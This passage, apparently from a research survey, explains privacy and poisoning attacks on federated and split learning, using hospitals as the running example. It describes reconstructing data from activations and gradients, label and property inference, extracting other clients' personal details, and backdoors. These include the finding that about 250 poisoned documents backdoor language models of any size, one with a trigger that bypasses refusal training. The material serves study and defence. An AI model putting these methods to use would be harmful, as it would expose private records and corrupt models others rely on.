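4. The server calculates gradients for the activations and returns them, and each owner uses its share to update its own layers.

The owners keep their raw data, and they compute less because the server trains most of the network. But *LightSplit* (2026) points out that the server receives each patient's activations separately. These activations can't be added together across patients, as secure aggregation does with updates, because the later layers need them separate to make a prediction for each patient.

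If the server knows an owner's layers, it can sometimes recover the input directly from the activations. For example, if a layer turns the record (x₁, x₂) into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the server receives 7 and −3, it can add them and divide by two to get x₁ = 2, then subtract 2 from 7 to get x₂ = 5. Real layers often discard some information, but an attacker can search for an input that gives nearly the same activations, much as in gradient inversion.

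The server can sometimes reconstruct an owner's records even if the owner keeps the first layers secret. An attack called UnSplit requires only the general design of those layers. The server alternates between guessing the input and guessing the layers until the two guesses together reproduce the activations the owner sent. A malicious server can also return false gradients that gradually train the owner's layers to produce activations the server can already turn back into records.

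*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that language models are particularly exposed because the server often has a copy of the model the client is fine-tuning. The server can use that copy to learn how activations correspond to text. An attack called BiSR first guesses the text from the activations, then refines the guess until it matches both the activations and the gradients. According to *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), the gradient provides possible tokens and the activations help choose among them. The paper also cites an audit of a deployed system that used decoy rows of data. The returned gradient revealed which rows were decoys, and the system's own privacy check had missed the leak.

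Returned gradients can also reveal labels to an owner who isn't supposed to have them. Suppose the hospital holds the diagnoses and runs the final layers, while the pharmacy supplies only prescriptions. For a simple yes-or-no prediction, the gradient at the output is the predicted probability minus the correct answer. If the model gives a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia, the gradient is

- 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 if she is healthy
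- 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 if she has pneumonia.

The sign reveals the diagnosis. The pharmacy usually receives a longer list of numbers, but if the final layer is simple, these are the same value multiplied by the layer's weights. Gradients for healthy patients then point in the opposite direction from those for pneumonia patients. The pharmacy can therefore sort its customers into two groups, and it needs only one known diagnosis to work out which group has pneumonia.

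More complicated networks weaken this pattern but may not remove it. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks that group gradients by the angles between them. In others, the attacker tries every possible label and chooses the one whose gradient matches best. An owner can also attack after training by adding an output layer to its own part of the network. It needs only a few labelled examples to train this layer to predict the remaining labels.

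In U-shaped split learning, the client keeps the labels and runs the first and last layers, while the server runs the layers in between. The server still receives gradients from the last layers, which can carry the same signal about the labels. Label leakage is especially serious for a language model because the label at each position is usually the next token, so a server that recovers the labels also recovers the text.

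## What can contributors and users learn about one another's data from the joint model?

Secure aggregation can hide each hospital's update from the server, but it can't hide the joint model, because the hospitals need to use it. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) points out that cryptography can guarantee that the parties learn nothing except the finished model, but doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. Anyone who can query that model can try the attacks that work on a single owner's model. The hospitals that trained it can do more, even if they follow the training procedure exactly.

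### What a contributor sees

Each hospital receives the joint model every round, so it can subtract its own update from the model's total change to get the other hospitals' combined update. If there are only two hospitals, each can recover the other's exact update, so secure aggregation gives them no protection from each other.

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents several attacks that use this subtraction. One of them exploits the model's table of embeddings, which has a row for every word or place name. A training step changes only the rows for items in the current batch, so a contributor can see which items the others used. In a test with two participants, the model learned to predict people's gender from the places they had visited. The attacker flagged a person's list of places as training data if all of them appeared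 in one batch. This method caught every list that was in the training data. When batches contained 100 people, 99% of the flagged lists were training data. With 2,000 people per batch, accidental matches were more common and the figure fell to 62%.

A contributor also holds the same kind of data as the others. Hospital A knows how discharge letters are worded and what usually comes just before a patient's name. It can use its own records to write prompts or train imitation models, while an outsider would first have to find similar data.

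### Extracting other owners' personal details

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, tested such prompts on language models that five clients had fine-tuned together on Chinese court documents for ten rounds. The attacking client found every name, address, birthday and other personal detail in its own documents and took the 50 tokens before each one. It gave the joint model each of these 71,006 passages 15 times and recorded the continuations.

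Another client's documents contained 8,870 details that the attacker's did not. Depending on the model, 19.7% to 30.7% of these details appeared at the start of at least one continuation. With 3 million prompts, which included shorter passages, the share rose to between 52% and 57%, but the attacker needed about 9,000 queries for each new detail.

Most of these details probably did not leak through federated training. One model, Baichuan2-7B, produced 2,566 of the victim's details before any client had trained it and 2,568 after joint training. Both versions produced 2,161 of these details. Of the rest, 407 came only from the joint model and 405 only from the original, so chance differences between runs might explain both groups.

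The court documents are public, so the original model may already have trained on them. It may also have guessed common names and dates, since it had more than a million tries. Hu and colleagues tested a defence that replaced the labelled personal details with asterisks before training, but the share extracted from another model fell only from 22.93% to 22.74%. Either earlier training on the documents or guessing would explain why the defence failed. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to overlap with the original training data and to details that their labels missed.

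To rule out such overlap, the attack was tested on two models that had not been pretrained on Chinese legal documents. It recovered 23.0% and 26.4% of the details after one round of federated training. This is better evidence that the clients' data leaked, but some of the matches could still be lucky guesses. The attacker also can't tell which details are real or which client they came from, and a correct birthday is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know whose it is.

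### Following the model from round to round

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, give clearer evidence that training itself causes leakage. Four clients fine-tuned Llama models for 60 rounds on emails from Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. They used each email only once. The researchers then gave the joint model the first 80% of an email and compared its continuation with the real ending. The table shows the share of endings it reproduced almost perfectly:

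| Rounds | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 51–60 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Larger models leaked more, and leakage grew as training went on. A contributor would rarely have 80% of someone else's email to use as a prompt, but even without a prompt, the models produced some texts that were nearly identical to training emails.

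They strengthened the attack by comparing each joint model with the one from the round before. If a token has just become more probable, the clients may have trained on it in that round. Suppose the model's probability for "Thursday" falls from 40% to 38% while "Friday" rises from 20% to 30%. The newer model still prefers "Thursday". The attack multiplies each probability by a weight that depends on its change, e^(change/τ), where τ sets how much the change matters. With τ = 0.1, the scores are

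- Thursday: 0.38 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.31
- Friday: 0.30 × e^1 ≈ 0.82.

Between the two, the attacker would now choose "Friday" about 72% of the time. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this method increased leakage by 13.4% when the attacker had part of the email.

Guo and colleagues tested four defences. Adding differentially private noise and penalising changes from the original model both reduced leakage but made the model fit its training data less well. Starting from a model with safety training also helped, though the stronger attack still worked on it. LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the parameters, kept leakage low in the two smallest models, but they learned little from the data, and the largest model began to leak soon after training started.

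They measured how much these defences harm the model's performance by its loss on the training data. This may exaggerate the harm, because memorising emails also lowers that loss. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, instead measured accuracy on separate medical tests. They planted real medical records in three clients' training data and found that LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten with little drop in accuracy.

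However, how much training data the model reproduces depends on the size of the tables that LoRA adds. In an experiment with pooled data, Bossy and colleagues repeated some records ten times. The model reproduced 0.3% of these records word for word when the tables were 16 wide, 21% when they were 64 wide and 50% when they were 1,024 wide.

### Learning about an owner's whole dataset

A hospital may want to keep its case mix (the share of its patients with each condition) secret because a rival in the same federation could use it to plan its own services.

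In *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), an early study of collaborative learning, a participant used the joint model to help train an image generator, which produced typical examples of a class. Melis and colleagues objected that, as with model inversion, the results resemble the training images only if all the images in the class look alike. For the class "female", the generator produces a generic face that doesn't show whether any particular woman was in the data. The attack also assumed that one participant held all the images of the class.

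Melis and colleagues tried to infer properties of participants' data that were unrelated to the model's task. Their attacker calculates updates from its own images with and without a property, trains a classifier to distinguish them, and applies it to the other participants' combined update. When two participants trained a gender classifier, the attack distinguished batches showing people in sunglasses from other batches with an AUC of 1.0. Averaging the attack's scores over many rounds extends it to a participant's whole dataset.

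Zhang and colleagues later showed that a contributor needs only the finished model's answers. In their main experiments, two parties trained a model together, and one tried to find out whether about a third or two-thirds of the other's records had some attribute. The attacker trained 100 imitation models on its own records combined with datasets of each kind. It then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds from the models' answers to the same set of up to 1,000 queries. The table shows how often it was right about the real model, where guessing would give 50%:

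| Data and hidden attribute | Attribute used in training | Attribute removed |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, patient's sex | 61% | 59% |
| Health records, number of claims | 75% | 71% |
| US census, income | 98% | 96% |
| US communities, income | 78% | 60% |

Removing the attribute often made little difference because other columns carry similar information. Occupation and working hours, for example, can partly reveal income.

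More owners make it harder to tell whose data has a given property. Suppose an attacking hospital works out that 30% of the patients in the joint data have pneumonia, compared with 10% of its own. If there is one other hospital of the same size, 50% of that hospital's patients must have pneumonia. If there are four others of the same size, the attacker learns only that their average is 35%. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the last party to join is especially exposed, because the others can compare the models from before and after it joined.

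More recent attacks estimate the share of each label in a client's data, which for a diagnostic model would be the client's case mix. The attacks that *FRIDA* (2024) describes need the client's own gradients for the model's last layer, so secure aggregation should make them much harder.

Differential privacy for single records doesn't hide such properties. Protecting each owner's whole dataset would hide them, but it requires far more noise. When Melis and colleagues tried this with up to 30 participants, the model failed to learn its task.

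### Finding out which owner supplied a record

Suppose an attacker already knows that a patient's X-ray was in the joint training data. If one of the five hospitals treats only cancer, finding out which hospital supplied the X-ray could reveal the patient's diagnosis.

*Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) defines this problem and solves it by comparing the models clients return after local training. If hospital C's model has a loss of 0.2 on the X-ray and the other four have losses around 1.0, the X-ray probably came from C. An extended version, *Source Inference Attacks* (2023), explains that the method beats guessing when each client's model behaves differently on its own data. The attacker needs the separate local models. A server can see them if there is no secure aggregation, but another hospital normally can't.

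A contributor can still sometimes work out which participant the information came from. If there are only two participants, anything that isn't the contributor's own must be the other's. Timing can also reveal the source. In one test by Melis and colleagues, a third participant with photographs of a particular person joined after 250 rounds, and the attacker's score for that person's presence rose from about 0 to nearly 1.

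The same reasoning applies when clients take part in some rounds and miss others. If signs of a record appear only when hospital C participates, C is the likely source. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) combines evidence from many rounds, using only the summed updates.

### Does federated training leak less than pooling the data?

Several studies have compared how much a language model memorises in federated training and in training on the same data pooled in one place.

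*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a 2020 experiment with artificial phrases planted in the training data. Models trained with federated learning memorised at most a third as many of these phrases as models trained on pooled data, and in some settings none. Hu and colleagues prompted models with the openings of training texts and also found less memorisation with federated training. Bossy and colleagues found that models usually memorised fewer planted medical records with federated training, but Llama 2 7B memorised slightly more, which they suggest was because each client used its own learning rate.

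Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found no clear difference. They trained a model for three clients and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with the clients' texts. The table shows how often a prompt produced a match:

| Task | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.56% | 0.43% |
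| Dialogue | 3.42% | 3.99% |
| Answering questions | 2.15% | 2.92% |

The detector also counts paraphrases and similar ideas, so some matches may be stock phrases. Udsa and colleagues think their results differ from those of the 2020 experiment because they looked at ordinary training text instead of unusual planted phrases.

Another test used the openings of one client's texts as prompts to extract another client's data. In summarising, 0.34% of prompts produced a match with texts from the client that supplied them, and 0.05% produced a match with texts from a particular other client. In dialogue, the rates were almost equal, at 1.53% and 1.45%. A contributor can therefore sometimes extract a victim's data nearly as often with prompts from its own texts as with prompts from the victim's.

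According to the survey, the 2020 experiment suggests that grouping the data by user is a large part of why federated training often memorises less. Bossy and colleagues report that differences between the clients' data and the averaging of their updates both seemed to contribute. But Hu and colleagues found the reduction even when they gave the clients similar data, so differences can't be the whole explanation. Although these differences may reduce memorisation, they make source inference easier, and Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that attackers can use them for membership inference.

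There is better evidence that the number of owners affects property inference. In the face experiments by Melis and colleagues, the AUC was around 0.8 with 12 participants and fell as more joined. For some writers of online reviews, though, it stayed high even with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. The researchers divided a fixed dataset evenly, so each participant had less data as the number of participants grew, and the experiments can't separate the two effects.

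The number of times the model trains on a record has a clearer effect on memorisation than the number of owners. In the federated experiments by Bossy and colleagues, memorisation increased with every round, and the model memorised records with ten copies far more often than records with one. If several of the five hospitals hold the same patient's discharge letter, the joint model may therefore memorise it more easily, and no hospital would find the duplicates by checking only its own files.

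## What can a dishonest contributor do to a joint model?

A hospital that follows the training procedure can only learn from what it receives, but a dishonest one can also change how the joint model behaves for everyone by poisoning its training data or the update it sends.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

Poisoned updates can do more damage than poisoned data, because training data can produce only certain updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that outputs the larger of two numbers, x and y. If x is larger, raising it slightly raises the output by the same amount. Otherwise, the output doesn't change, so the gradient for x is always 1 or 0. A client that writes its own update can send a gradient of 50, which no training record could produce.

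Poisoning updates requires more control over the client than poisoning data. An attacker can poison a phone's data by changing the text or photographs on it, but to poison its updates he has to break into the training software, so he will probably control fewer phones. The server can't inspect the clients' data for poison, as Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*.

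Some attackers want to make the model worse for everyone. A small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time, because hospitals whose joint model is right 80% of the time may not know it could have reached 85%. Other attackers plant a backdoor, which ordinary tests miss because the test data doesn't contain its trigger. The trigger can be an artificial mark or something that occurs naturally, such as a striped background behind a car.

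### Why plain averaging is fragile

Suppose five hospitals send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 for one parameter. The mean is 104/5 = 20.8, although four of the five updates are close to 1. An attacker who can guess what the others will send can set the mean to any value. For example, if the attacker sends −14, the mean is (4 − 14)/5 = −2, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

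Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates. Here are some common rules, applied to the same five updates:

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all the updates | 20.8 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the largest and smallest values, then averages the rest | 1.03 |
| Norm-bounding | Shrinks any update longer than a limit (here 2), then averages | 1.2 |
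| Krum | Keeps the one update that is closest to its neighbours | 1.0 |

A real update has millions of parameters. The median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately, while norm-bounding and Krum treat the update as a whole.

Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours. With five updates and one suspected attacker, it uses the two nearest. An update of 1.0 is 0 away from the other 1.0 and 0.1 from the next closest, so its score is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. The update of 100 scores 98.9² + 99² ≈ 19,582. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score, and a variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

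These rules need an honest majority. If three of the five hospitals send 100, the median is 100. An attacker might get a majority by registering fake clients, which is called a Sybil attack. The defence in *FedNIA* (2025) also assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

A careful attacker would send a less extreme value than 100. In an attack called Little Is Enough, he estimates the average and spread of the honest updates, then shifts each parameter from the average by a small multiple of the spread. In the example, he might send 0.9, which lowers the trimmed mean from 1.03 to 0.97. The server can't reject 0.9 as extreme, because an honest hospital sent the same value. The shift is tiny, but the attacker can repeat it for every parameter in every round.

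### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

Suppose instead that the fifth hospital is honest but treats only children, and its update is 3.0 because children's X-rays look different. The ordinary mean, 1.4, would reflect that update, but the median is still 1.0, and Krum still keeps an update of 1.0. With either rule, the joint model learns very little from the children's hospital and may do badly on its patients.

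Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of different rules for combining clients' updates when there was no attack, using CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 clients with different kinds of data. Averaging, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding all reached 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached 46.9%, probably because it keeps only one client's update in each round.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that differences between owners also make poisoning easier and weaken robust aggregation. When honest updates vary widely, a harmful update can be further from the average without standing out.

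### How much damage is realistic?

Many early studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for poisoned data and 0.01% for poisoned updates. They tested these shares on a server that simply averages the updates:

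| Data | Accuracy, no attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That seems overstated for poisoned updates, which lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 percentage points on two of the three datasets. But simple defences worked well. With robust aggregation, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in most settings, and norm-bounding protected the model about as well as more complicated rules. Limiting how much data each client could contribute was also very effective against poisoned data.

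These percentages don't apply to the five hospitals, where one dishonest member is 20% of the clients. For federations of up to 100 organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging. They consider poisoned updates unlikely in such federations, because the members have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards don't reduce the harm an attack would do, since someone who hacked one hospital could still send an update of 100.

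A phone can attack only in the rounds for which the server selects it. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies ignore this. If the server picks 10 of 100 phones at random each round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. The server has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a particular phone five times in a row.

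Researchers retested about 15 attacks with 1% to 10% of clients malicious, clients selected at random, and differences between clients in data, computing power and connections. Several attacks that had looked strong in idealised tests either stopped working or clearly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, which would make them easier to notice. Results also varied more between datasets and from round to round. The attacks weakened even though the server used plain averaging, with no special defence. Most real systems may also lack such a defence, since only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning.

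Random selection gives the hospitals no protection if all five take part in every round. It doesn't reliably stop backdoors either. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, tested backdoors with 10% of clients malicious. In the repeated attack, malicious clients poisoned part of their data whenever the server selected them. In the one-round attack, they all took part in the same round and scaled up their updates. The table shows how often CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger got the label the attacker wanted:

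| Server's rule | Fixed trigger, repeated attack | Fixed trigger, one-round attack | Optimised trigger, repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Norm-bounding | 48.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 100% |

The trimmed mean and norm-bounding stopped the one-round attack because the scaled updates were extreme. Both defenses did little against the repeated attack, whose updates looked much like honest ones. Krum, by contrast, was vulnerable to the one-round attack. The malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum gave them good scores.

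In the last column, the attacker used the joint model to design a trigger that resembled natural features of the label he wanted. Such triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began, so part of the problem is that ordinary image models are easy to fool, and a better aggregation rule can't fix that.

Distributed backdoors, in which each malicious client plants a different piece of the trigger, did become weaker under realistic conditions. The original study found them more effective than planting the whole trigger, but it assumed that the malicious clients took part in the same rounds. When clients were selected at random, the distributed backdoor worked 37.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the whole trigger.

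Some defences try to identify malicious clients and remove them. One of these, FLDetector, mostly removed honest clients, because 60% of the updates it flagged were honest. Evaluations of other defences may overstate how well they work. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) examines evaluations of 50 defences and warns that some datasets are so simple that attacks fail even without a defence, which can make a useless defence look effective.

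### A scraped corpus has many contributors

When a company trains a language model on web pages, any of the millions of people who wrote those pages could have written something to influence the model. The company still counts as a single data owner, and Luqman and colleagues don't list data poisoning for that setting.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

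*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the backdoors it tested took roughly the same number of poisoned documents to plant, regardless of model size. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

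The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which can offset the extra clean text. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor.

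The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the backdoor worked.

An attacker could probably get 250 documents into a web-scale corpus. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus. Voting defences that certify robustness to a given number of poisoned records would take a lot of compute here. In the worst case, each of the 250 documents corrupts a different model, so the developer would need to train more than 500 language models on separate parts of the corpus for the clean models to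 win the vote.

It is less clear whether such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and earlier studies were inconclusive. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours might need more poisoned documents.

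### Poisoning that makes other people's records leak

A contributor can also use poisoning to learn about someone else's records. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of attack in *Truth Serum*. It makes the model's behaviour depend more heavily on the record the attacker is targeting.

Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray by a majority vote of the three most similar images in its training data. An attacker has a patient's X-ray, which shows pneumonia, and wants to know whether another hospital contributed it. He adds three images to the training data: an exact copy labelled "pneumonia", an exact copy labelled "healthy", and a slightly altered copy labelled "healthy". He then asks the classifier to label the original X-ray.

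- If the patient's record is in the data, the three closest images are her own and the two exact copies. The vote is 2 to 1 for "pneumonia".
- If it isn't, the three closest are the attacker's. The vote is 2 to 1 for "healthy".

The attacker has made the classifier's answer depend on whether her record is in the training data, so he can find out from a single answer. Adding many correctly labelled copies of her record would not have worked, because the classifier would then answer "pneumonia" whether or not the original was there.

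Mislabelled copies have a similar effect on neural networks, even though these don't count votes. The copies train the network to label the image healthy, so the correctly labelled record becomes an outlier with a large influence. On CIFAR-10, eight mislabelled copies of each targeted picture raised the share of members that LiRA identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Without poisoning, unusual records are the most exposed, but poisoning removes much of the protection that ordinary records have. Among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. A patient with a typical X-ray can therefore also be at risk if an attacker already has the image and can contribute to the training data.

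An attacker who contributes a lot of data can make everyone else's records easier to identify at once. Tramèr and colleagues simulated two parties with 12,500 pictures each, where the attacker gave all its pictures the same label. This mislabeling reduced the share of pictures outside the training data that the attacker wrongly flagged from 24% to 3% when identifying half of the other party's records. Cryptography that hides each party's data during training doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker follows the protocol and only chooses what data to put in.

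Poisoning can also help extract text. Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit number in a language model's training data. Adding 64 poisoned sentences reduced the typical number of guesses needed to find it from 9,018 to 230.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) extended this to federated training. The attacker knows the wording around a secret number, such as "Alice's social security number is", but not the number itself. The malicious client trains on the same wording with random numbers and lowers their probabilities, while an honest client trains on the true record, which raises the true number's probability. The true number then stands out from the alternatives, and the attacker can extract it by querying the joint model.

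In the experiments, one of ten clients was malicious and targeted 100 secrets held by the others. A secret counted as extracted if the joint model gave it a probability above 50%, which means an attacker would usually get it within two tries. Across nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters, the attack extracted 83% to 100% of the secrets, compared with 0% to 7% without poisoning. It also worked on models that read images, where the secrets were patients' numbers on medical forms.

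The attack did little harm to the models' usefulness. For eight of the nine language models, the average score on six standard tests fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Llama 3.2 1B's average fell further, from 52.8% to 49.0%. The hospitals would therefore be unlikely to notice the attack from the joint model's performance.

These rates may be higher than a real attacker would achieve. The researchers invented the secrets and gave them a fixed format. Clients also made ten passes over their data in each of 80 rounds, so an honest client could have trained on the same secret 800 times. A joint model trained for less time would probably memorise less.

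Al Mamun and colleagues tested four defences on one of the smaller models, GPT-2 Small:

| Defence | How it works | Stopped the attack? | Rejected honest clients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Averages the updates closest to their neighbours | No | Yes |
| FreqFed | Groups updates by their frequency patterns | No | No |
| MESAS | Applies several statistical tests to each update | Yes | Yes |
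| AlignIns | Checks whether each update points in an unusual direction | Yes | No |

Multi-Krum kept the malicious update even when it kept only three of the ten updates. AlignIns did best, but an attacker who knew about it might be able to adapt. All four defences examine individual clients' updates, which secure aggregation hides. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns more generally that privacy protections can make attacks harder to detect.

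Differential privacy should help against this kind of poisoning because its guarantee holds even when the dataset is poisoned. Tramèr and colleagues tried a less demanding alternative, capping how much loss a single record can contribute. A moderate cap greatly weakened their attack on individual records, but it did little to stop ordinary membership inference and didn't stop the attack that exposes everyone's records at once.

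Al Mamun and colleagues tested differentially private training on GPT-2 Small, without federated learning. With this training, the poisoned model no longer output the secret number. They then tried a second attack, which measures the model's loss on many possible numbers and looks for one that stands out from similar numbers. The true number ranked first only when the noise was so small that ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it stood out less than the average wrong number. These results don't support their description of the attack as a way around differential privacy.

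However, the protection made the model much worse. Even without poisoning, its loss on new text was 4.77 at ε = 10, compared with 0.68 when it trained with almost no noise.

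## What changes when several owners each keep or contribute a model?

The five hospitals don't have to finish with one joint pneumonia model. Each can train its own and still benefit from the others' patients. Luqman and colleagues give only personalised federated learning as an example of this setting, but there are other ways to cooperate, and they reveal different things to different parties:

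| Arrangement | What each hospital shares | Who receives it | Who ends up with which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised federated learning | Updates to some or all parameters | A coordinating server | Each hospital has its own adapted model |
| Exchange of predictions | Its model's answers on public X-rays | A coordinating server | Each hospital keeps its own private model |
| Training between peers | Its current parameters | Other hospitals | Each hospital has a copy, and the copies grow alike |
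| Merging | A finished model | Whoever merges the models, sometimes the public | Users get one merged model |
| Separate expert modules | A finished module | Whoever assembles the modules, sometimes the public | Users get a combined model with removable parts |
| Joint prediction | Random-looking pieces of its model | Two computing servers | Each hospital keeps its own model, and users get only answers |

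### Keeping part of a model private

In personalised federated learning, hospitals may train some parameters together while each fits the rest to its own patients. Sending fewer parameters to the server should reveal less about the patients, but how much less depends on which parameters stay private.

Ban and Ji (2025) study this choice for language models in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*. LoRA's first narrow table, A, reduces the layer's input x to a short list of numbers, and its second, B, turns that list into a change in the layer's output.

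An earlier method had clients send the server only their A tables, which looked alike across clients and so seemed to hold shared knowledge. Ban and Ji found that the tables looked alike mainly because they started from the same random numbers. Training barely changed A but changed B a lot. When eight clients each had a different language task, sharing only B gave an average score of 66.3 out of 100 across the tasks, compared with 44.3 for sharing only A.

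Ban and Ji compared accuracy, not privacy, but the gradients suggest what a curious server could learn. Let g be the gradient at the layer's output. For a single input, the gradients are

- for A, (Bᵀg)xᵀ
- for B, g(Ax)ᵀ.

Every row of the gradient for A is a multiple of x, so a server that receives it can usually work out the input apart from its scale. The gradient for B contains only Ax. Suppose x = (2, 5, 1) and A adds the first and third numbers. The gradient for A shows the proportions 2 : 5 : 1. The gradient for B reveals at most the sum, 3, which the input (0, 9, 3) would also give. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and tables 16 wide, the server would get 16 numbers about the input from the gradient for B, instead of 4,096.

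Keeping A private should therefore make reconstruction harder, even though B seems to carry more of what the model learned. It might not hide a hospital's case mix, because the case mix could affect B as a whole.

Personalisation also creates versions that an attacker can compare. All five hospitals have the shared parameters. If hospital C lets the others query its adapted model, they may be able to compare a record's loss before and after the adaptation, as in the attacks on updated models. The adaptation used only C's patients, so the other hospitals' records don't help to hide them.

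### Exchanging predictions instead of parameters

A hospital can also keep all its parameters private and share only predictions. This is called federated distillation, and a round works like this:

1. Each hospital trains its own model on its own X-rays.
2. The server chooses some public X-rays, and each hospital sends back its model's scores for them.
3. The server combines the scores and returns the result.
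4. Each hospital trains its model to match the combined scores.

The hospitals can use different types of network, and they send far less data than in ordinary federated learning. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) tested three such systems with ten clients. On one division of CIFAR-10 among the clients, those that trained alone averaged 46.1% accuracy, and the three systems raised this to between 67.9% and 75.4%.

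The predictions still reveal the mix of labels in a client's data, because an uncertain model tends to give higher probabilities to the classes that were most common in its training data. In one test, a network trained on many pictures of cats and trucks gave pictures of horses an average probability of 57% for "horse", 22% for "cat" and 7% for "truck".

To use this, the server chooses equal numbers of public pictures from every class and averages a client's probabilities over all of them. The averages are its estimate of the client's label mix, which for a hospital is its case mix. On the same division of CIFAR-10, the estimate was off by an average of 3 percentage points per label in one of the systems, compared with 8 for random guesses. The largest error for any label averaged 10 points, compared with 20. The estimate was less accurate when clients' data were very unbalanced.

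The server can test for membership if it already has a patient's X-ray. It adds the image to the public set, and all five hospitals send back predictions for it. The other four hospitals' models can serve as the reference models that LiRA normally needs. Suppose their scores for the correct diagnosis average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while hospital C's model scores 2.75. A model that had not trained on the image would score that high only about 0.3% of the time, so C probably has the image. But with only four models, the server can estimate the average and spread only roughly.

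If the other hospitals' patients differ too much from hospital C's, the server can instead distil hospital C's predictions into several student models and use those as references. Shi, Ouyang and Wang report that both methods found many members at low false-positive rates.

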